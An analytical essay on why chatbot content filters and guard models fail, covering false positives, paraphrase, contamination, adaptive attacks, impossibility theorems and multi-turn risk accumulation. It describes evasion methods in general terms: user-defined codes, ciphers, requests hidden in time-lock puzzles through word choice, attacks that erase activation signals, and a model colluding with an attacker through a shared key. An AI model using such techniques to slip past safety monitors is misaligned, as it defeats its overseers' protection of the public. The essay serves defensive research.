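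A string rule is a poor substitute for a rule about meaning, partly because the same meaning can be worded in so many ways. "The shop shuts at five" and "After five you'll find the door locked" mean the same thing to a customer but share almost no words. If a sentence has ten words and each has two synonyms, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, even without changing the word order or translating the sentence. The same words can also mean different things. "How do I kill it?" might be about a frozen computer program, a weed or the neighbour's dog.

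People have long used coded words to get posts past filters, but their readers have to learn the code. For example, friends planning a surprise party on a forum that the guest of honour also reads might call it "the dentist appointment". They would have to explain the phrase to everyone they invite, and the more people know it, the more likely it is to leak. Codes for forbidden things leak to moderators in the same way.

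A chatbot user can define a code in one sentence, and the model will use it for the rest of the session. No other person needs to learn the code, so the user can ask for a new one the next day, and moderators may never see the same code twice. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers had the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones, one of the tricks that exchange classifiers are meant to catch.

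A filter can therefore miss a harmful meaning when new text expresses it in an unfamiliar form, such as a metaphor, a story or specialist language. It can also flag innocent text that contains alarming words.

### Alarming words in innocent text

In June 2020, YouTube blocked chess podcaster Antonio Radić's channel for "harmful and dangerous" content. It restored the channel within 24 hours without giving a specific reason. Radić suspected that the cause was talk of black against white. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) tested whether hate speech classifiers could make such a mistake by running two of them on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. The classifier trained on tweets flagged 1.25% of the comments, and the one trained on posts from a white supremacist forum flagged 0.43%.

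The researchers then read 1,000 of the flagged comments. They judged that 82.4% were not hate speech, 11.9% were, and 5.7% were unclear. One innocent comment described White as "stomping all over Black's defenses". The researchers suspected that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" had triggered the classifiers.

The 82% means that precision was only about 12%, largely because real hate speech is rare on chess channels. It is not the false positive rate, which was only about 1% for the classifier trained on tweets. The study also doesn't explain what happened to Radić, since KhudaBukhsh said in a statement quoted by The Swaddle that the researchers didn't know what tools YouTube used.

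Newer systems still make this kind of error. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term "pseudo-malicious prompts" for harmless requests that contain words associated with harm. Their examples include a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake, one about Harry Potter's criminal history, and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Any system that understands the cake question can recognize it as harmless, but a thief could ask the shopkeeper's question word for word and get the same useful answer. No system can tell those two people apart by reading the question better, so the policy has to specify whether the model may answer both.

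*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how guard models respond to harmless prompts with one, two or three words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, or only four prompts. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none, but it also misses most of the harmful prompts in some other tests.

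Training data can cause this problem, as in Jigsaw's example of a classifier that treats the word "gay" as toxic. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for the same fault in defences against prompt injection. Inserting one trigger word, such as "override", into harmless prompts increased refusals by up to 50%. A random technical term of similar length had no such effect.

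They also found that position could matter as much as vocabulary. When they put two harmless exam questions into one prompt, a Llama 3 model trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without StruQ, the model refused 4% of the second questions. This is probably because attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt. In a small test with 61 harmless samples, *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that StruQ refused about 70% of texts with trigger words, including advice on how to "ignore" blank spaces when comparing two files. These defences do a different job from content filters, but both learn from labelled examples and can pick up the same kind of shortcut.

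Developers have made progress on this error. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a guard called Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a newer guard, LR-Guard. Both figures come from the guards' own developers.

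A filter that catches more harmful text can also flag more innocent text. Zaratiana and colleagues added two checks to GLiGuard, either of which could mark a prompt as unsafe. GLiGuard's F1 score rose from 93.4 to 98.7 on a test of plainly harmful prompts, but fell from 73.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI's moderation test, which has more borderline cases.

### The same answer in other words

Guard models can also change their verdict when an answer's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard scored two refusals on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, probably because the second contains the word "unsafe."

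To measure the problem, the two researchers had a small language model reword chatbot answers and discard any version whose meaning had changed. They then counted how often at least one rewording changed a guard's verdict. Across six guard models, this happened to fewer than 1% of the answers first rated confidently safe, but to between 36% and 75% of those first rated confidently unsafe, depending on the guard.

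The second result is the worrying one, because an attacker needs only one version of a harmful answer that passes. But the exact percentages are uncertain. Several are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that some guards had rated very few answers confidently unsafe. The same small model wrote and checked the rewordings, so some of them may have removed the harm.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give every version of an answer nearly the same score. When they used the average of the original scores as the target, the guards became less accurate. They also became more consistent, but partly by rating more text as safe. Training with a more cautious target cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81% and slightly improved accuracy for five of the six guards.

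The improvement carried over only partly to styles not used in training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 58% to 37% among answers confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10% among those confidently rated safe.

### Public test prompts and fresh ones

Most published scores for guard models come from public test sets, which developers can study and may include in their training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts placed a request in a professional setting, such as research or a company security check. Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a guard labels correctly, was much lower on the new prompts for most guards.

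The comparison is flawed because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. A guard that never flagged anything would have scored 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one without memorising any prompts. Catch rates are a fairer comparison. The table gives estimates of them, calculated here from Young's counts and percentages. The estimates are ranges because the results don't include how each guard did on the ten harmless new prompts.

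| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Catch rate, public | Catch rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

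Young concludes that every model did substantially worse on new prompts. The catch rates support this for the three strongest guards, which caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts but at most about half of the new ones. But Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point fall in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 for coping well with new attacks, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

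The drop for the strongest guards is too large to be due to chance in the sampling, but memorisation is only one possible cause. Many of the public prompts are outright requests for something criminal, while the new ones are subtler, and some might not be harmful at all. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. A real vendor could ask that, so a guard may be right to let it through. Young acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of a change in the kind of prompt. A cleaner test would use new prompts in the same style as the public ones.

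*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even bigger drop. One detector's F1 score fell from a perfect 1.000 on a test that overlapped public data to 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts. That comparison is weaker still, because the unseen prompts were a different kind of text.

Even so, Young's results make it unsafe to assume that the average F1 of 90.0 in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* would hold for requests with a plausible professional excuse. Standard tests can also give full marks to a guard that only reacts to a trigger word because, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, they usually provide only a safe or unsafe label, with no record of the evidence for it.

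Young also noticed a failure that has no equivalent in older classifiers. Two of the guards sometimes replied to the prompt instead of classifying it, including some of the material they should have flagged. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did it in 11.1%.

### Specialist subjects and other languages

Specialist vocabulary can hide harm even when nobody is using it as a disguise. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset, to allow for risk. Someone who wants to conceal large haircuts may be planning to deceive investors, but a filter that can't interpret the term won't flag the message.

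In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. Three language models from different companies then labelled the results. The table compares F1 scores on these prompts with average scores on six public tests.

| Classifier | Public tests | Specialist test |
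|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 32.3 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| ExpGuard 7B | 85.7 | 93.3 |

The fixed-category services missed nearly everything, partly because of what their policies cover. Perspective checks for toxicity, insults and threats, so a polite question about hiding losses falls outside its categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found similarly low scores on a test built from the EU's AI Act. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first Llama Guard averaged 0.13 and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail averaged 0.28, but Granite Guardian reached 0.68.

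WildGuard did as well on the specialist prompts as on the public ones, so technical language doesn't make every general guard less accurate. On answers, its F1 score was lower for medicine (62.8) than for finance (82.4) or law (83.1). ExpGuard, the team's own model, had an advantage because its training data was made in much the same way as the test data. Without the specialist training data, its score for prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's.

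Some labels are open to dispute. The dataset labels a question about arbitrage betting (backing every outcome with different bookmakers to guarantee a profit) as harmful, with the caveat that the practice isn't always illegal. People with banking experience checked the finance labels and mostly agreed with them, but no specialists checked the labels for medicine or law.

When Choi and colleagues disguised specialist prompts with known jailbreak methods, some guards flagged more of them than when the prompts were undisguised. The team suspects that these guards failed to detect the harm in the plain questions but detected the signs of a jailbreak. Such a guard might stop a clumsy attacker but let through an expert who asks the question directly.

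There is less evidence on languages other than English, because Young and Choi's team both tested only English. Young's review cites studies in which guards did consistently worse outside English. It also cites one in which ChatGPT produced unsafe output about 81% of the time in languages with little training text, but that figure measures the chatbot rather than a separate guard. Another study, covering ten languages, found that models were safer in widely used languages when people asked plainly, but easier to break in those languages with deliberate attacks. So although Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects, it may not work equally well in all of them.

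### Attackers who respond to the defence

Unlike a fixed test set, an adaptive attacker changes approach after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

Fixed tests overstate robustness because they measure an average, while an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attacks in a test set, and each new attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. Someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can do better by learning which changes help. Test sets also go out of date, because their prompts worked against some earlier model and developers have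 had time to train on them.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, however long it took. They assumed attackers had ample computing power, and some of their attack methods need access to a model's internals. Their success rates therefore don't predict how often an ordinary chat app user would succeed, especially if the provider notices hundreds of failed attempts. A fixed sample of realistic requests is a reasonable test of how well a defence handles people who ask once and give up.

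A detector's results can change completely when attackers adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues attacked HiddenDetect, which checks a model's activations for signs of refusal. With full access to the model and the detector, they adjusted their prompts until those signs disappeared, and HiddenDetect caught almost none of the attacks. They report that their own detector still caught 85% of the attacks they adapted to it, but they designed those attacks themselves, and outsiders might find more effective ones.

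### The price of disguise

Getting past a filter is useful to an attacker only if the answer is still good. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much disguising a question reduces accuracy by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond. This is a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each, so random guessing would score 25%. The model got 74.2% right when the researchers asked normally. When they used two disguises that scattered the question through other text and altered the form of the answer, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

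Losses of this size matter most when a task has several steps that must all be right. As a rough illustration, suppose a procedure has five steps and the model's chance of getting each one right equals its accuracy on this test. It would get the whole procedure right about 22% of the time when asked normally, 3% under the milder disguise and 0.4% under the harsher one. An attacker could ask repeatedly and compare answers, but someone without expertise would struggle to tell which was correct. Accuracy matters much less for a threatening letter, so losing some of it may offer little protection there.

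The gap between the two disguises worries the researchers. The model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under one and 49% under the other. The loss in performance therefore depends on the disguise, and attackers can look for disguises that reduce it. Two examples can't show how small the loss might get.

A test of one model also can't show whether stronger models lose less accuracy when they use a code. A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes when following a complicated code, and it could lose more accuracy and still be useful. If a newer model scored 95% normally and kept the same 49% of its advantage, it would score about 59% when using the code. It would need to keep about 70% of its advantage to match Opus 4's normal score of 74.2%.

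Guard models also improve, and a better one may decode messages that an older one missed. But providers usually make the guard smaller than the chatbot to save time and money, so the chatbot may be able to decode a message that its guard can't.

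## Can a perfect filter exist? The impossibility theorems

A perfect filter would stop every forbidden text and let through every permitted one. A filter can easily do one of these by blocking everything or blocking nothing, but several researchers have published proofs that no filter can do both. If those proofs apply to real chatbots, better training can't remove all the errors that guard models make on new wording.

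The proofs concern the worst case. They show that a filter must fail on some text, however rare. The catch rates in earlier sections are closer to the average case, because they measure how often a filter fails on a sample. A filter that is wrong only about a single text nobody will ever write is imperfect, but its users are no less safe. Each proof's practical importance depends on whether its premises hold for a real chatbot and how often anyone would encounter the failure.

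### Programs that no filter can judge

Chatbots can write computer programs, and a provider may want to block programs that do damage. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can do this perfectly, because some questions about what a program will do are undecidable. A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single procedure always finishes with the right answer, whatever the input. Such a procedure exists for checking whether a text contains the word "bomb", but none can determine for every program whether it will ever delete its user's files.

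Suppose someone builds a perfect checker for programs that delete files. A programmer can then write a program that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on the program's own text and does the opposite of the verdict. The program deletes files if the verdict is "harmless" and stops without deleting anything if the verdict is "deletes files". The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

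Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. Whether a program is malware depends on what it does, so Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can enforce a rule against malware correctly on every program.

The theorem assumes programs of any length and computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it "does not technically apply" to real programs and computers, which have limits. They argue that predicting what programs will do is hard in practice too, as the long struggle to detect malware shows. That is a fair point, but it rests on experience rather than the proof.

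The argument also assumes that the policy is about the behaviour of programs, but most of a chatbot's policy isn't. Whether a message is a threat, for example, doesn't depend on what happens when a computer runs it. The 2023 paper limits its impossibility claim to programs. *Position*, the revised version by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), states in a summary box that no algorithm can universally judge whether text is permissible, which is a broader claim than Rice's theorem supports.

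### Any answer could be in code

Glukhov and colleagues have a second proof, which does work for texts of limited length. It has three premises:

- If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is also forbidden for any reader who can decode it.
- The model can apply any reversible code that a user describes.
- The filter reads only the answer, and the provider doesn't know which codes the reader knows.

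From these they conclude that the provider must either forbid every text or permit every text.

A toy example shows how the proof works. Suppose a model can produce only four texts, A, B, C and D, and the policy forbids only D. The reader might know a code that swaps D with one of the other three.

| Code the reader might know | Text on the screen | Text the reader recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A and D | A | D |
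| Swap B and D | B | D |
| Swap C and D | C | D |

The filter cannot rule out any of these codes, so under the first premise it must block A, B and C as well as D. The only other consistent policy is to permit all four. The same argument applies to more texts, because for any permitted text and any forbidden one, some reversible code pairs the two.

One objection is that models follow codes imperfectly, as Claude Opus 4 did with the disguised science questions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that models make mistakes, but expected them to make fewer with tools that run code for them.

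The codes in the proof are also stranger than the ones people use. To define a swap between A and D, the user must already know D, the forbidden instructions, and so doesn't need the model. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would choose a general code, such as a cipher, that works on text the attacker hasn't seen. But a cipher usually turns sentences into gibberish, which a filter can block.

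The strict result of Glukhov and colleagues assumes that the filter reads only the answer. Exchange classifiers also see the message in which the user explains the code, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover such filters. They add that these filters would still face undecidable questions about programs and miss harm that a user assembles from separate requests.

The most debatable premise is that the policy depends on what a reader can decode. If the policy just lists D, a filter that blocks exactly D is perfect. Real providers want something in between. They want to keep weapon instructions from users, whether or not the instructions are in code, but they don't consider a weather forecast dangerous because some reader might have a private code that gives it another meaning. The proof rules out a filter that reads only answers and covers every private code anyone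 might have, but few providers would ask for such a filter.

### A puzzle that takes longer than the filter has

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles to prove that a filter much weaker than its chatbot can have a blind spot that no amount of training will fix.

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of calculation. In a design from 1996, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, then publishes n with a starting number r. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, squares that, and carries on until there have been t squarings:

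solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers at once doesn't help. The maker has a shortcut, because anyone who knows p and q can replace the enormous exponent with a much smaller one:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

solution = r^e mod n

For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 3 and t = 10, so n = 77. A solver squares ten times and ends at 4. The maker finds that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60. The maker then only has to compute 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77, the same result as the solver's. With primes hundreds of digits long and tens of billions of squarings, the maker still finishes almost at once, but a solver may need hours.

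In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle like this and hides it in the wording of an innocent prompt. A request for a poem might begin with "could you" or "would you", and the poem might be "short" or "brief". Each choice between two equally likely words can carry one binary digit, so a long enough prompt can carry the whole puzzle and still read normally. The model in the proof recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish these word choices from the random ones in any other prompt.

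The theorem depends on such puzzles existing. Nobody has proved that they do, but the assumption is standard in cryptography. A quantum computer could break the 1996 design, though some newer designs may resist quantum attacks.

The theorem also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic because the guards in use have far fewer parameters than the leading chatbots. But the theorem measures the gap in steps of calculation, and the gap must be large. A typical puzzle that takes t steps to solve is secure only against solvers limited to about t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, a puzzle that took the model a million steps would defeat filters limited to about a thousand. The theorem might therefore not apply to a guard half the size of its chatbot.

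The theorem establishes that there is a model no fast filter can protect. The main objection is that this model, which Ball and colleagues built to find and unlock hidden puzzles, may seem contrived. They acknowledge this, but reply that someone who filters a model from outside, without knowing its internals, needs a method that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator that doesn't trust the provider, but a provider that filters its own chatbot only needs a filter that works for that chatbot.

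Ball and colleagues also appeal to the history of cryptography, in which weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to serious attacks. Their example is the 2016 attack on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum network. The thief took more than $60 million using re-entrancy, a flaw in which a program runs again before it has finished updating its records. Until then, the flaw had seemed to be only a theoretical problem. The example is a good reason not to dismiss contrived results, but it can't show how often they turn into attacks, because theoretical flaws that never do are usually forgotten.

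### What happened when researchers tried it

Real chatbots do something similar to the model in the proof, though much simpler. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Berkeley researcher Jaiden Fairoze and his collaborators wrote forbidden requests in a basic letter cipher and told the models to decode them first. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok then gave out the forbidden information.

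*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published at the ICLR conference, adds a test with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share each guard let through.

| Guard | Plain prompts | Same prompts in five simple encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 34% | 66–88% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 79% | 78–92% |

Encoding made a large difference to Llama Guard, but ShieldGemma missed most of the prompts even when they weren't encoded. Both guards date from 2024. The table doesn't show how often a chatbot decoded the request and answered it.

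These experiments confirm that chatbots can read text that small guards can't, but they don't test the theorem. Undoing a simple cipher takes very little calculation, so developers could train a guard to recognise one. The theorem is about puzzles where such training wouldn't help.

### The separate result on answers

Ball and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. The difficulty comes from their definition of harm, which relies on an imagined measure of an answer's long-run harm that neither the model nor the filter has access to. In the proof, each answer contains a hidden puzzle that would take any practical filter far too long to solve, and the puzzle's contents determine whether the measure counts the answer as harmful.

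The theorem assumes that harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to detect. Their example of a hard case is a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of clients. A filter might let it through, and the damage would appear only when a company carried it out. An expert can, however, recognise step-by-step weapon instructions in plain English by reading them. The theorem applies to weapon instructions only if they are disguised and the user has more time to decode them than the filter has.

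The two versions of the paper emphasize different results. The 2025 abstract presents challenges in filtering "both prompts and outputs" and ends with the claim that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. The 2026 abstract focuses mainly on prompts and immediately mentions the difference in computing power, with output filtering as a second result in one "natural setting". The new abstract and title both drop the claim about intelligence and judgment. The 2026 version matches the proofs better, since the theorem about prompts has the more realistic premises.

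Both abstracts still conclude that filters outside the model can't achieve safety. The proofs support this if safety means a guarantee for every possible model, but not if it means an acceptably low rate of harm from one particular chatbot.

### Which rules allow a perfect filter

In the technical report *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long identify exactly which policies a perfect filter could enforce. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and a filter as a program that always finishes with a verdict. They also assume that the model can produce every finite text. Under these conditions, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

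Half of the proof is immediate. If a procedure can always decide whether a text is forbidden, that procedure is a perfect filter.

For the other half, suppose a perfect filter exists and someone wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden. The filter may need the user's prompt as well as the answer, so the person first tries combinations of prompt and random choices, one by one, until the model produces the text. This search always ends because the model can produce every text. The person then gives the prompt and the text to the filter, which classifies the text correctly because it is perfect. This works for any text, so the policy is decidable.

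If the policy is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which the theorem rules out. Amer and colleagues also show that a filter which catches everything an undecidable policy forbids must block infinitely many permitted texts.

The table shows how they classify several kinds of rule.

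| What the policy forbids | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Texts containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic | No |
| Programs that ever take a harmful action | No |
| Programs that take a harmful action within a fixed number of steps | Yes |
| Messages that lead a perfect follower of instructions to a harmful action | No |
| Any set of texts below a fixed length | Yes |

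The last row matters most for chatbots, which all have a maximum answer length. That limit makes the number of possible answers finite, so in principle a list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. The list would be impossibly long, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different answers of 1,000 tokens. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out a perfect filter for a real chatbot or show that one would require a lot of computation.

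The row about messages concerns an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues say that this result isn't a theorem about persuasion. The table has no row for harassment or hate speech. For those, people first have to agree on which texts the policy forbids, and a proof about decidability can't settle that.

Decidable rules can hold up well in practice. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that compared each answer with a fixed list of secrets the model was supposed to protect. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. But a plain search for a password wouldn't find it spelled backwards.

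### A proof based on Gödel's theorem

Another proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts the incompleteness theorem, in which the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which said in a June 2026 announcement that the proof shows no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

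Vassilev's proof doesn't establish this. The statement it shows to be unprovable is that every program able to print a certain forbidden prompt is longer than a certain length. A filter can block the prompt without settling that question. If a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", a word search enforces it perfectly, even on prompts for which the statement about program length has no proof.

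NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is sensible because attackers keep breaking real defences. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke most of the 12 they attacked.

### Error rates

None of these proofs shows how often a filter will fail. Amer and colleagues say so and give a short argument for it. For any pattern of use and any tolerance, such as one text in a million, some finite list of texts accounts for all but that fraction of the traffic. A filter that passes the permitted texts on this list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and wrongly blocks fewer than one text in a million. This works even for an undecidable policy. The argument shows that such a filter exists but not how to build it, because someone would still have to label the texts on the list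 correctly.

A low average doesn't protect against someone who searches for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues express this with a simple bound:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the least harm that such an answer does. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and one attacker in ten succeeds. The filter then lets through about ten harmful answers in every million uses, which would barely change its average accuracy. This hardly matters if the answers are rude jokes, but it is a disaster if they are working recipes for a nerve agent. The proofs don't give values for α, σ or λ, so providers have to estimate them from testing and their own traffic.

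Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a limit by experiment in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They put filters around a range of models and gave the filters increasing numbers of queries. The measured rate of harmful answers fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. They suggest that this floor is lasting. However, their filters relied largely on keywords and simple rules, and keywords also determined which answers counted as harmful. The floor may therefore reflect weak filters or wrong labels, and better classifiers might achieve a lower rate.

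For policies that depend on the meaning or effect of text, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and attacker, instead of promising that a system will never produce certain text. This would be more useful because someone could check whether the system meets the rate.

### Filters that read the model's internals

Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while it is running. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Anthropic's production system, which includes a probe that reads the model's activations, even though the probe does only a tiny fraction as much computation as the model. To answer a hidden request, the model has to decode it, and the decoded request must then influence the activations. A probe might recognise the request there without having to decode it.

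Probes fall outside the theorem, but they can still fail. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small classifier on the final-layer activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The classifier had an F1 score of 99% on one set of prompts and about 83% on two others, and it ran in under a millisecond. But the researchers left the adversarial prompts out of the first set. They also took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, which may be too early to catch a request that the model decodes as it writes. Zhang and colleagues, who had full access to a model, removed the signs in its activations that one detector relied on.

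Inspecting a model's internals also has a theoretical limit. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a game in which an attacker alters a program so that it misbehaves on one secret input, called a trigger. The defender has to notice the trigger when it arrives. If a strong form of program scrambling is possible, no efficient defender can do this for every program of reasonable size. This too is a worst-case result, about programs scrambled on purpose. The paper also proves that an efficient defence exists for some simpler kinds of program. Nobody has shown that ordinary chatbots belong to either group.

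### A filter as capable as the model

A filter that could do as much calculation as the model could solve the same puzzles, so the theorem about prompts wouldn't apply to it either. Ball and colleagues raise two difficulties with such a filter in their 2025 version: a provider that trusted it could use it as the chatbot and discard the original model, and someone would have to make sure the filter itself followed the policy.

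A provider could get around the first difficulty by using a second copy of the chatbot, instructed to judge exchanges instead of answering them. The copy would be as capable as the original, and the provider wouldn't have to develop another model. But the two would probably share weaknesses, so a story that misled one might mislead the other.

The 2025 version also proves that if a model and an attacker share a secret key, no filter fast enough to be practical can recognise their hidden messages, even if it has more computing power than the model. This requires the model to cooperate with the attacker, so it matters more to people who distrust the model itself than to a provider whose users are trying to trick an ordinary chatbot.

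The more immediate obstacle is computation, since running a second full-size model on every exchange could roughly double the amount required. A cascade requires less, but if its first stage is a small text classifier, a coded request can get past it, which is the weakness Ball and colleagues' theorem describes. A probe in the first stage avoids this problem because it uses the full-size model's own internal computations.

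## Harm that builds up over many messages

Even a filter as capable as its chatbot can miss harm if it judges each exchange separately. Suppose a user asks when the night shift at a local hospital ends, then which car park the nurses use, then how well lit it is, and then how to find out whether a particular nurse is working tonight. Someone collecting a friend from work might ask any of these questions. Together, they suggest that the user may be stalking the nurse.

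Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this pattern conversational risk accumulation. By their definition, a session shows it if three conditions hold:

- The session as a whole breaks the policy.
- A classifier that reads one exchange at a time gives every exchange a score below its threshold, τ.
- Some classifier that also reads the earlier exchanges gives at least one exchange a score at or above its own threshold, θ.

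For a session S made of the exchanges t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, the conditions are:

y(S) = 1

max g(tᵢ) < τ

max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

Here y(S) is 1 if the session breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, g is the classifier that reads single exchanges, and G is the one that also reads the history.

The third condition requires only that some suitable G exists, and even a classifier that gave every session the highest possible score would qualify. The definition is useful only if G also does not flag harmless sessions. The second condition depends on how good g is, so the same session can count as accumulated risk for a weak classifier and as an ordinary violation for a better one.

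### Adding up the scores

The simplest way to take account of history is to combine the scores of the separate exchanges. Suppose the four hospital questions score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so they all pass a threshold of 0.5. If each score were the probability that the exchange is harmful, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of them is harmful would be:

1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.76

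A system that used this formula would flag the session. But 20 innocent exchanges that score 0.05 each give:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The system would also have flagged that session, at the fourteenth exchange. Raising the threshold to 0.7 separates these two sessions, but an innocent conversation that scores 0.05 per exchange passes 0.7 after 24 exchanges. With this formula, the system will flag anyone who talks for long enough, at any threshold below 1.

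Averaging the scores removes the penalty for length. The hospital session averages 0.30 and the innocent one 0.05. But a user can lower the average with small talk. If the same four questions appear alongside 20 harmless exchanges, the average falls to about 0.09.

Both formulas also leave out the most important information. The hospital questions are alarming because they concern the same person and place, which can't be determined from four numbers alone.

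Mishra and colleagues tried to keep more of this information. Their system measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much the model has revealed about each person or organisation, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. They tested it on sessions they generated from templates, each with eight user messages. Each harmful session had a harmless counterpart on a similar topic.

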